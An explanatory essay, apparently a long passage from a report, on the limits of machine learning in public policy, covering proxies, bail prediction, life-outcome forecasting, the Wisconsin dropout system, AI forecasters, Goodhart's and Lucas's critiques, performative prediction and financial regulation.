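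The same approach would do harm in sentencing. People who believe in punishment and people who believe in reform disagree about what a sentence is for, and neither side is likely to accept a published figure that gives its principle a weight of 40 per cent. As with the loan criteria, a government can keep the compromise by programming the agreed table into ordinary software. It could still use a learned system for factual questions, such as which training courses help prisoners to find work.

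For a single large decision, the system can leave ministers to weigh the aims. One researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* recommends building explicit uncertainty about competing objectives into a system, so that it will "hand the dilemma back to the humans". Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has tried similar techniques on plans for dams in the Amazon basin, which supply clean energy but damage the rivers. Such a system would present all three loan schemes, because none beats another on both jobs and repayments. The ministers could then choose C without explaining why. This works less well with five aims and ten thousand options. Few options would be worse than another on every aim, so the list would stay long and whoever shortened it would have most of the power.

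It doesn't work at all for the 50,000 businesses that then apply for a loan. No minister will look at those applications, so something else has to decide each one. If the ministers can't agree on an aim, they would do better to agree on criteria and a minimum repayment rate than to let a contractor choose the weights.

A ministry could give a language model the vague wording that the ministers agreed on, but the model would still have to accept or refuse businesses that have many employees and poor prospects of repaying. Human officials tend to differ on such cases. One office favours jobs and another favours repayment, so each minister can live with the overall result. A single model with a single approved prompt would probably favour the same aim in most of these cases, and one minister would lose out without the ministers ever having debated the choice.

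## Measuring and predicting society

Whatever aim the ministers choose for their loans, a system deciding the 50,000 applications has only the data in each file. A file might contain a bakery's turnover, tax returns and debts. It probably won't show that the owner is about to retire, or that the only other bakery in town closes next month. In the technocrat's problem, a government needs data both to measure the outcomes it cares about (y) and to learn how its choices affect them (f). A better search or a clearer objective can't make up for bad data for either purpose.

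### What becomes data

Governments can't directly measure many of the things they care about, so they use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins. A court may want to know whether a man will commit another crime, but the available data record arrests, not all crimes. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in the public sector, warn that more police in a neighbourhood can mean more arrests whatever the true crime rate. Suppose people commit 1,000 offences a year in each of two districts, and the police make an arrest for 20 per cent of them in the more heavily policed district and 10 per cent in the other. A system trained on those arrests would learn that the first district is twice as dangerous, and more records of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

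Changing the proxy can correct one error but leave others. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database of convicted offenders* trained its models on convictions because an arrest may reflect only a police officer's suspicion, while a conviction requires a court to find guilt. The paper acknowledges that convictions miss undetected crimes and crimes never proved in court. Convictions also depend on where the police patrol, because offenders must be caught before they can be convicted.

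Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, points out that gross domestic product, the best-known economic statistic, has excluded unpaid household work and nature since its invention in the 1940s. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it, GDP rises even though the children get no more care. Coyle doesn't think GDP has been a terrible measure of progress, because living standards have risen along with it. But governments use it to guide policy, so they can easily neglect what it excludes.

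*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, explains why states simplify in this way. Officials in the capital can't tax or manage what they can't compare, so the state sorts people, land and trees into standard categories. Scott called the result legibility, meaning that the state can understand the public. (Weyl used the same word for systems that the public can understand.) In one of Scott's main examples, German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted a steady income from timber. They first counted the wood in the existing forests and then replaced many of them with rows of a single species, which were much easier to count. The early harvests were excellent, but later ones were much poorer, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and mixed species that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost the grazing, firewood and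 medicinal plants that the old forests had provided.

The foresters' tables became more accurate because the foresters changed the forest to match them. Coyle describes the same feedback in economic statistics, where categories influence what people do in ways that make the data fit them better. A machine learning system trained on such data may therefore score very well on tests that don't show what the categories left out.

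### Hayek's argument and Sunstein's reply

Shalizi's estimate of how long it would take to plan an economy assumed that the planner already had all the numbers. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that getting them was the main problem. The opening of his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, quoted in Pałka's *Algorithmic Central Planning* (2020), grants that with complete information about people's preferences and the available means, the problem of planning would be "purely one of logic". But Hayek argued that nobody ever has that information, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. The shipper's knowledge is valuable for only a few days, so it would be out of date by the time a ministry had collected it.

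Hayek's solution was the price system. If a large tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without needing to know why. Epstein's *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge* explains that people know their own costs and the prices they hope to get, and that prices convey this knowledge to everyone else.

Technology has weakened part of this argument. A port authority can now track every ship by satellite, and a tax office can receive sales data the same evening. *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Acemoglu, 2023) raises the possibility that AI has fundamentally changed the debate. But some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice, so no sensor can record it beforehand. For example, a woman may not know how much she would pay for a winter coat until she sees one she likes.

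Hayek argued that central planners lack local knowledge, and the same problem arises in a benefits office. A caseworker may know that a claimant missed three appointments because the bus route closed, while the central database records only the absences. Hayek's solution, market prices, is of little use here because the office can't decide claims by price.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has tried for years to answer Hayek on behalf of government. American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of a rule before they adopt it, often without the knowledge they need. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* (Sunstein, 2014) offered three responses: agencies can publish a draft and invite comments from people who know more, check a rule's effects after adopting it, and run experiments. A post on the blog Knowledge Problem (2015)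 objected that Sunstein treated knowledge, information and data as roughly the same thing. A bus driver, for example, can do his job very well without being able to write down everything he knows about it in a comment to an agency.

Sunstein later extended his answer to learned systems in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), which argued that they can often correct human judgement, which suffers from bias and noise (deciding similar cases differently for no good reason). Judges deciding on bail, for example, give too much weight to the current charge and are swayed by the defendant's mugshot. A judge also seldom learns what happened to the people she released, while a central database can cover hundreds of thousands of such people and so contain knowledge that nobody on the spot has.

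Sunstein accepts that algorithms have limits much like those of Hayek's planners. Algorithms may lack local knowledge, and they struggle with sudden shocks, with preferences people hide, and with events that depend on how people influence one another. He leaves open how far more data will help. He therefore argues mainly that records are more useful than the decision-makers' own knowledge in many repetitive decisions, rather than that Hayek was wrong.

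### Judges, bail and the missing outcomes

Bail decisions test this claim quite directly, because the judge sees the defendant, while the algorithm has only the case file. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Courts record missed appearances themselves, so this outcome avoids most of the problems with using arrests as a proxy for crime.

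Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. In the cases held back for testing, judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

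It is much harder to show that the model would have made better decisions overall. If a judge jails a man whom the model would release, nobody can observe whether he would have come to court. The judge might have jailed him because he said he was leaving the country, a remark that isn't in his file. A model trained only on released defendants with similar files would then overestimate his chance of coming to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any system trained on the results of past decisions. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a tax office doesn't know what it would have found at the firms it never audited.

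Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases in New York reach judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, set aside the ten the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The lenient judge released all 90, so the records show what happened to everyone in the comparison. The model's 80 had better outcomes, so the model was better than the strict judges at choosing the extra people to jail.

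This method can't assess what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. To simulate replacing all the judges' decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar files to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, then checked how much the results depended on that estimate. In the simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, but violent crime and other offences also fell. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

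The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, using only the information in the files. It made better decisions than the judges did, which Hayek might not have expected. Factors missing from the files, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, seem to have made the judges' decisions worse on average.

This is the strongest evidence that a learned system can improve a public decision, but bail suits prediction unusually well. Courts handle huge numbers of similar cases, the outcome is known within months, and jailing a defendant obviously prevents him from missing court. The gains are also estimates from past cases, because the model never replaced judges in a real court.

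### The Fragile Families Challenge

A child-protection agency or a school has the harder task of predicting how someone's life will go over several years. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well anyone can do this, using a study of families with children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents and later the children and their teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. By the time the children were nine, the data contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

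The organisers chose six outcomes from the survey at age 15, which outside researchers had not yet seen. They were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted or was in material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or joined a training scheme. Competing teams received these outcomes for half of the families and tried to predict them for the others. The organisers withheld the answers for the final test so that teams could not adjust their models to fit them. 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

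Nobody predicted any of the outcomes very accurately. The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared errors were a fifth smaller than those from guessing the average, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller. With a score of 0.05, the typical error shrinks by less than 3 per cent.

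The organisers also made a simple benchmark model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The winning models were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many entries were worse. Salganik and colleagues therefore recommend that, before paying for a complex model, a government compare it with a simple one and with expert judgement.

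The competition took place in 2017, so the methods are old. But newer algorithms alone would probably not have changed the result much, because the teams used a wide range of techniques and their predictions were still closer to one another than to the truth. For eviction, job loss and training, the errors were large for the families who experienced the event and small for the rest. A model that predicts no evictions can be right about most families, but it is useless to an agency trying to prevent evictions.

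### Why the errors persist

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. In most interviews, the main interviewer did not know which way the model had been wrong, so as not to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

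Lundberg and colleagues divided the error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the data on a person, p(X) the system's prediction and m(X) the true average outcome among everyone with the same data, then

average of (Y − p(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − p(X))².

Irreducible error is the part with Y − m(X), the gap between a person's outcome and the average outcome for people with the same data. It exists because people with identical data still have different lives. The other part is learning error, which arises because the system has not found the right average. Suppose two children with identical files get grade averages of 2 and 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. A system that predicts 2.5 for both has an average squared error of 1.25, and a better algorithm could remove only the extra 0.25.

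The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had a happy early childhood, but her father died after the last survey the model could use, and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended school online and did well upstairs, where his parents could see him. He then spent one term in the basement playing video games, which happened to be the term the survey measured, and his average fell to 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour looked after her before school and her grandparents gave her and her mother a home. The survey had never measured this support.

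Hennessey's case shows how a proxy can fail for one person even when the question is sensible. At nine, she said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her answer gave the model no way to distinguish her from other children who chose it. A government could have reduced this error by collecting detailed records of family quarrels, but most people would rather accept a less accurate model.

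Collecting more variables can help distinguish people from one another, but it can also increase the learning error because it leaves fewer similar cases to learn from. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a linear model with all pairwise interactions would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the teams had training data on only 2,121 families. Adding families reduces this error but doesn't help predict the effects of events that haven't happened yet.

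*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to the fixed division between reducible and irreducible error, because researchers are rapidly eliminating some kinds of error that once seemed permanent. Lundberg and colleagues can accept much of this, since they say irreducible error depends on the task and on what researchers measure. The useful question for a government is whether it could obtain the missing information, and at what cost. For example, a database compiled when Bella was nine could not have included her father's death, which happened later.

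Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal in predictions of this sort. They allow that prediction may work much better over a very short period, or when a few facts capture most of what matters, such as when the past value of an outcome strongly predicts the next one. Bail is closer to these exceptions than the children's school grades are, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The court looks months ahead rather than six years, and a defendant's record includes how he behaved after earlier arrests.

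### Who will do badly, and what would help

An official with an accurate prediction may still not know what to do, because some decisions depend on whether an action will work. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues illustrated this in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas keep people dry and have no effect on the weather. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain, which even a perfect forecast wouldn't show.

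Many public decisions depend partly on how much an action would change the outcome. Suppose a school has one place on a tutoring scheme. Without tutoring, Ann has a 30 per cent chance of graduating and Ben has a 70 per cent chance. Tutoring would raise Ann's chance only to 32 per cent, because her main problem is that she works nights, but it would raise Ben's to 85 per cent. A risk score would correctly rank Ann as more likely not to graduate, but tutoring would help Ben far more. To learn this, the school would need evidence on how tutoring changes results for students like each of them.

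From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of graduating on time. Schools received a list of students' names, each marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students (*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023).

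The system ranked students well. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of high-risk students and about 90 per cent of students statewide. Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with the poor results of other attempts to predict life outcomes, but the difference is smaller than it looks. If 26 per cent of students were labelled red (high risk), the rest were labelled green (low risk), and they graduated at these rates, the labels would have an R² of only about 0.16, lower than the best score for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. The real system also had a yellow group and gave exact scores, so its R² would differ. Students labelled red were three times as likely as the average student in the state not to graduate on time, but most of them still graduated on time.

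Perdomo and colleagues then estimated whether the labels helped students. A small difference in score could change a student's colour, so students just on either side of a cutoff were nearly identical apart from the label. Any jump in graduation at the cutoff was therefore probably caused by the label and the school's response to it. A higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 per cent, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The method measures the effect only near the cutoffs, and the students at the greatest risk of not graduating could have benefited more or less than those near them.

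The result may have been weak because schools didn't know what to do with the warning. The department recommended that they look at high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. After 11 years of predictions, the state therefore had almost no data on which kinds of help worked.

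Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have given mixed results. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly in the schools that used early warnings. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that fewer students failed courses. The trial measured absence and course results over one year, so it can't show whether more students graduate.

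Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. The state's districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a school, such as its size, budget and average family income, provide most of what a model can learn about its students' chances of graduating. Within a single school, test scores and other individual data add little. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

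The state could therefore have sent help to the worst-off schools instead. Suppose it has 1,000 places on a scheme that raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Individual scores might select students with an average chance of 60 per cent, while choosing by school might select students with an average chance of 75 per cent. Either way, the scheme would produce 50 extra graduates, so the greater accuracy of the individual scores wouldn't increase the number who graduate.

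This assumes that the scheme works equally well for everyone who isn't nearly certain to graduate. If it worked best for the students at greatest risk, individual scores would be more valuable. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Still, choosing by school is cheaper and easier to explain, and it directs attention to problems a state can fix. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

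*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes a broader case against using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction, a practice it calls "predictive optimization". It describes seven recurring flaws, including poor proxies, low accuracy, weak ways for people to contest decisions, and the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. The paper found that these flaws applied widely across eight real systems, and argues that they undermine the usual justification for such systems, that they are accurate, fair and efficient.

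The argument is strong against a dropout score with no plan for acting on it. It also applies to bail, even though everyone knows what jail does, because Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation compared only jail and release. A defendant may miss court because he forgot the date or couldn't find childcare. A reminder or a childcare voucher might get him there without jailing him, and for much less money. However accurately a model predicts missed appearances, someone has to try these alternatives and record the results to learn which ones work.

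### Language models as forecasters

The models in these studies learned from tables of past cases, so they can fail when the world changes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of an employment office whose predictions become less accurate as the labour market changes, and note that an event like the pandemic can have the same effect suddenly. Coyle argued in 2022 that human judgement regains the advantage when the environment changes unexpectedly. Language models have since weakened that argument, because a model given current news doesn't depend entirely on past patterns.

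In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. A typical experiment might show some people a message about climate change and others nothing, then ask everyone the same question. The researchers had GPT-4 play people of different ages, sexes and political views, and compared its average answers for those who had seen the message with those who hadn't. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was about as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so GPT-4 can't simply have memorised the results.

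A high correlation means the model ranked the effects well, but its estimates of their size can still be wrong. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4's predictions did tend to be too large. They were also less accurate on a second set of large studies, which included field experiments that measured people's behavior as well as what they said.

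Language models are much worse at predicting individuals. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed a large group of Americans extensively, gave a model each person's answers, and asked it to respond to 19 new studies as that person would. The model's answers correlated with the real person's at only about 0.2 on average. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, very detailed data on a person did not make that person predictable. A health ministry could reasonably use such a model to choose which of 20 vaccination leaflets to test first, but it shouldn't use one to predict which citizens will refuse the vaccine.

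Public forecasting tournaments provide a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers when participants make their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which anyone can estimate the probability of dozens of events, such as an election result or a ceasefire, and revise the estimate as news arrives. Participants score well by being more accurate than the others. In the summer cup of 2025, the best AI entrant, made by the British company Mantic, came eighth. The first report of an AI winning a seasonal cup came in September 2026.

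Winning one tournament of a few dozen questions involves a good deal of luck, so it can't establish that the winner is the best forecaster. But the rise from eighth place to first suggests that AI forecasters now compete with very good human ones on questions of this type. Weyl objects that experts' models leave out what people like them never encounter. That objection has less force against a system that can draw on local newspapers in 50 languages, although the system still lacks knowledge that nobody has written down.

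### Which policy questions these forecasts can answer

Tournament questions mostly concern events that the forecaster can't influence and have a clear answer within months. Governments have many questions like this. An energy ministry wants to know whether gas prices will double by January, and an aid agency wants to know whether a harvest will fail. Both face umbrella decisions, because storing gas or food makes sense if the risk is high enough. A good AI forecaster could already be useful for these decisions.

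A minister deciding whether to adopt a policy has to compare what would happen with and without it. If the government raises the minimum wage, nobody will observe what employment would have been otherwise. This is the selective labels problem on a national scale. Forecasters in a tournament can predict the results of both choices, but the organizers can score only the forecasts for the choice the government makes.

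Even accurate forecasts of what will happen with and without a policy can mislead. Suppose an AI forecaster estimates that unemployment next year will be 6 per cent if the central bank cuts its interest rate and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Both estimates may be accurate, because central banks usually cut rates when the economy is getting worse. A minister who took the difference as the effect of the cut would wrongly conclude that lower interest rates increase unemployment.

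Experiments can separate cause from coincidence when a government makes many similar decisions. Wisconsin could have offered tutoring to a random half of the students with red labels and mentoring to the other half, then compared their graduation rates. A learned system could then direct each kind of help to the students who gain most from it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend methods that estimate what would happen to a person under each possible decision, and explain that without randomisation these methods depend on assumptions the data can't confirm. A central bank can't run this kind of experiment because it sets one interest rate for the whole country.

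## When people respond to the policy

A central bank has only one interest rate to experiment with, and employers, unions and investors also watch what it does and adjust their prices, wage claims and investments. Most public policy concerns people who can find out what the government is doing and respond to it, whereas a hurricane takes the same path whatever forecasters predict. A model of society (f) that was accurate under one policy can therefore fail under the next, even if the data were correct and the training went well.

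In the mid-1970s, two economists and a psychologist separately described versions of this problem. Each of their "laws" involves a different mechanism, though people often treat the three as one.

### Lucas, Goodhart and Campbell

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments compared policies, which was to use large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that the equations in these models summarised people's decisions, which depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations, and therefore the equations.

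His best-known target was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, because prices rise before wages and employers hire more people. For twenty years, inflation varies around 2 per cent and everyone expects 2 per cent. A system trained on those years learns that unemployment equals 7 minus inflation. It predicts unemployment well in any years its engineers held back for testing, because those years come from the same period.

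A government that wants 3 per cent unemployment then follows the system's advice and raises inflation to 4 per cent. This works until unions and employers come to expect 4 per cent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 4, even though nobody has cheated and every figure is true. Getting unemployment back down to 3 per cent would take inflation of 6 per cent, and later 8.

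Goodhart's law concerns the figure a government tries to control. In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England had equations linking the amount of money in the economy to incomes and interest rates. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which re-examined the equations a little later, reports that one of the economists had judged them accurate enough to guide monetary policy. The relationships then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

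Goodhart meant his law as a joke, he recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a blog's reprint of his account. He had expected the relationships to deteriorate somewhat after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74, but was struck that they seemed to fail worst for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets.

A British scheme known as the "corset" shows how this can happen. On and off between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Some companies then borrowed by selling short-term bills to investors, with a bank only guaranteeing repayment. The money statistics left out this borrowing, so the targeted figure looked better than the economic conditions it was meant to track. When the Bank scrapped the scheme, much of the borrowing returned to the banks and the measured money supply jumped.

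In what is now called Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a government relies on a social indicator to make decisions, the more the people who produce the figures will corrupt them, and the more the indicator will distort the work it is meant to monitor. In Atlanta, officials judged schools by test scores. State investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals at 44 schools had been involved in cheating, which included correcting children's answers after the test. A model trained on those results to predict dropout would have rated some struggling children as low-risk, and they might have missed help.

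An audit could catch the Atlanta teachers, but it wouldn't help with the Phillips curve, where there is no false figure to find. The corset is in between, because the deposits were real but had become a less informative measure of borrowing for the Bank.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general mathematical framework for predictions that change the outcome they predict because people act on them. In one of its examples, a bank gives a customer a high risk score and therefore charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

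In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ tries to fit a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model officials are using, so Perdomo and colleagues write them as D(θ). Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining, which in this notation means repeating one step:

new θ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(old θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model, because no other model fits that data better. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it produces, D(θ), is lower than the error any other model would have on its own data.

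An invented policing example shows what can happen. Residents of a district report 10 offences a month. The police also send patrols according to a forecast, and the patrols record offences that nobody would have reported, so

recorded offences = 10 + k × the forecast.

Suppose k is 0.5 and the police start with a forecast of 0. They record 10 offences and retrain the system, which now forecasts 10. The next month they record 15, then 17.5, and the numbers settle at 20. An auditor who then compared forecasts with records would find no errors, although half of the recorded offences were recorded only because of the patrols. In another district, where residents report 15 offences but most crime happens indoors and patrols record nothing extra, the forecast would settle at 15. The police would rank this district as safer than the first, although its residents report 50% more offences.

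If k is 1.2, the police record 10 offences, then 22, then 36.4, and the total keeps growing until they run out of patrols. Patrols can also deter crime. If they prevented more offences than they added to the records, k would be negative, and with k at −0.5 the forecast would settle at about 6.7. The records alone don't show how many offences the patrols found and how many they prevented.

The general theorem has a similar condition. Perdomo and colleagues call a system ε-sensitive if changing its parameters by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times that amount. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", which is roughly how much of the data would have to move and how far. In the policing example with positive k, ε is k. They proved that retraining quickly settles on a stable model if ε is small enough and the error measure is smooth and sufficiently curved. For the squared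 error in the policing example, ε is small enough if it is below 1. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model is also not necessarily the best one, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose half of the applicants have strong files and half have weak ones. If scores had no effect, 70 per cent of the strong group and 30 per cent of the weak group would repay. But the bank charges people with high scores less interest, so every 10 points a score is above 50 adds 2 percentage points to the chance of repaying, and every 10 points below 50 subtracts 2.

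Retraining settles on scores of 75 and 25, which exactly match the percentages of the two groups that repay. The average squared error is 0.1875. A model that gives scores of 83.3 and 16.7 is wrong about both groups, because 76.7 and 23.3 per cent repay. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because its extreme scores make the borrowers easier to predict, partly by making people with weak files more likely to default.

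"Optimal" here therefore means only that the error is as low as possible. A ministry might charge weak businesses less interest to help more of them survive, but a system set to minimise prediction error would not recommend a lower rate for that reason.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title, reports later proofs that retraining settles in several more complicated settings, including ones with many competing systems and ones where inaccurate predictions make people lose trust. Retraining also settles for generative models trained partly on their own output, as long as that output is a small enough share of the data. This could matter to a government whose language models draft reports that later models learn from.

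All of these results require people's response to be fairly mild. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when the response is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. The paper uses a mixture of models instead, and its stability guarantee holds however people respond. But this guarantee would not fix the problem with the forecast of 20 offences, which was already stable because it fitted its own data perfectly.

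The police could estimate k by sending extra patrols to a random half of similar streets and comparing the offences recorded in each half. They could then subtract the patrols' contribution and recover the 10 reported offences. They would still need another measure, such as a survey of victims, to find out how much crime the patrols prevented.

### Applicants who change their data

Nobody in the policing example is trying to influence the forecast, but applicants for a loan or a benefit have good reason to. Computer scientists call the problem of making decisions about such people strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, work on strategic classification usually starts from what each person stands to gain, while performative prediction assumes only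 that the data don't shift too much when the model changes.

Suppose the ministers' loan scheme scores each business on its accounts and lends to those that score 60 or more, because businesses with such scores usually repay. A loan is worth £5,000 to a business. A business can raise its score without becoming any sounder, for instance by delaying payments to suppliers so that it seems to have more cash, and each extra point costs it £500. A business will therefore pay for up to 10 points, so every business with a true score of 50 or more gets a loan.

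The ministry can respond by raising the cutoff to 70. Only businesses with a true score of at least 60 can now reach it, so the loans again go to the right businesses. But a sound business with a true score of 60 has to spend £5,000 on its accounts to get a loan worth £5,000. If businesses with clever accountants can buy points for £250 each, they can add 20 points, so one with a true score of 50 can get in. No single cutoff then works, because one high enough to keep out weak businesses with clever accountants would also reject more of the sound businesses without them.

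Retraining can make this worse. Once many weak businesses have learned to delay their payments, having plenty of cash no longer predicts repayment, and the new model gives it less weight. Businesses then learn to manipulate whatever the new model relies on instead. Keeping the model secret would slow them down, but honest applicants need to know how the ministry will judge them, and the ministry would have trouble defending a secret rule in court.

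The ministry can sometimes benefit from the way people respond if it chooses its data well. If the score depends heavily on how much a business owes, owners may pay down their debts, which makes them more likely to repay the new loan. The ministry therefore needs to know what causes repayment as well as what predicts it. Officials often know which figures applicants can fake, and they can leave those out even if this makes the score less accurate on past data. But the workers who bunched their income in the AI Economist's simulation didn't fake anything, so a better audit would not have stopped them.

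### Supervising banks and preventing crises

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, have applied these ideas to financial regulation. Their analysis separates two jobs. One is to supervise single firms, which involves checking for fraud, protecting customers and making sure that each bank manages its risks. The other is to keep the whole financial system from collapsing. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI will generally help with the first job and may mislead the officials who do the second. They judged a range of tasks by six criteria, four of which appear here for some of the tasks:

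| Task | Data | How much the rules change | Objective | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | Small |
| Risk management in single firms, routine forecasting | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Complex | Severe |
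| Global crisis | Very rare or missing | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

The ratings are two economists' judgements rather than measurements, but their reasons are persuasive. A supervisor who checks thousands of transactions a day soon learns which alarms were false. The typical rich country, by contrast, has a systemic financial crisis in only one year in 43. Records from 40 countries over 40 years would contain about 37 crisis years, many from the global crisis that began in 2008.

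Because crises are rare, false alarms can also outnumber true ones. Suppose a system correctly flags 90 per cent of crisis years and wrongly flags 5 per cent of calm ones. In 430 years of records with 10 crisis years, it would raise 9 true alarms and 21 false ones. A central bank that forced banks to cut lending at every alarm would be wrong 70 per cent of the time, and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

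Crises also differ from one another, though Danielsson and Uthemann think they have the same basic causes: firms borrow too much, they rush for safe assets when frightened, and nobody can see who is in trouble. The details are new each time, partly because governments fix whatever caused the last crisis. Before 2008, banks had packed risky American mortgages into complicated securities. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that the authorities had not collected much of the data they needed to see the danger, and could not legally combine some of the data that did exist. They conclude that AI is least reliable for the most important decisions.

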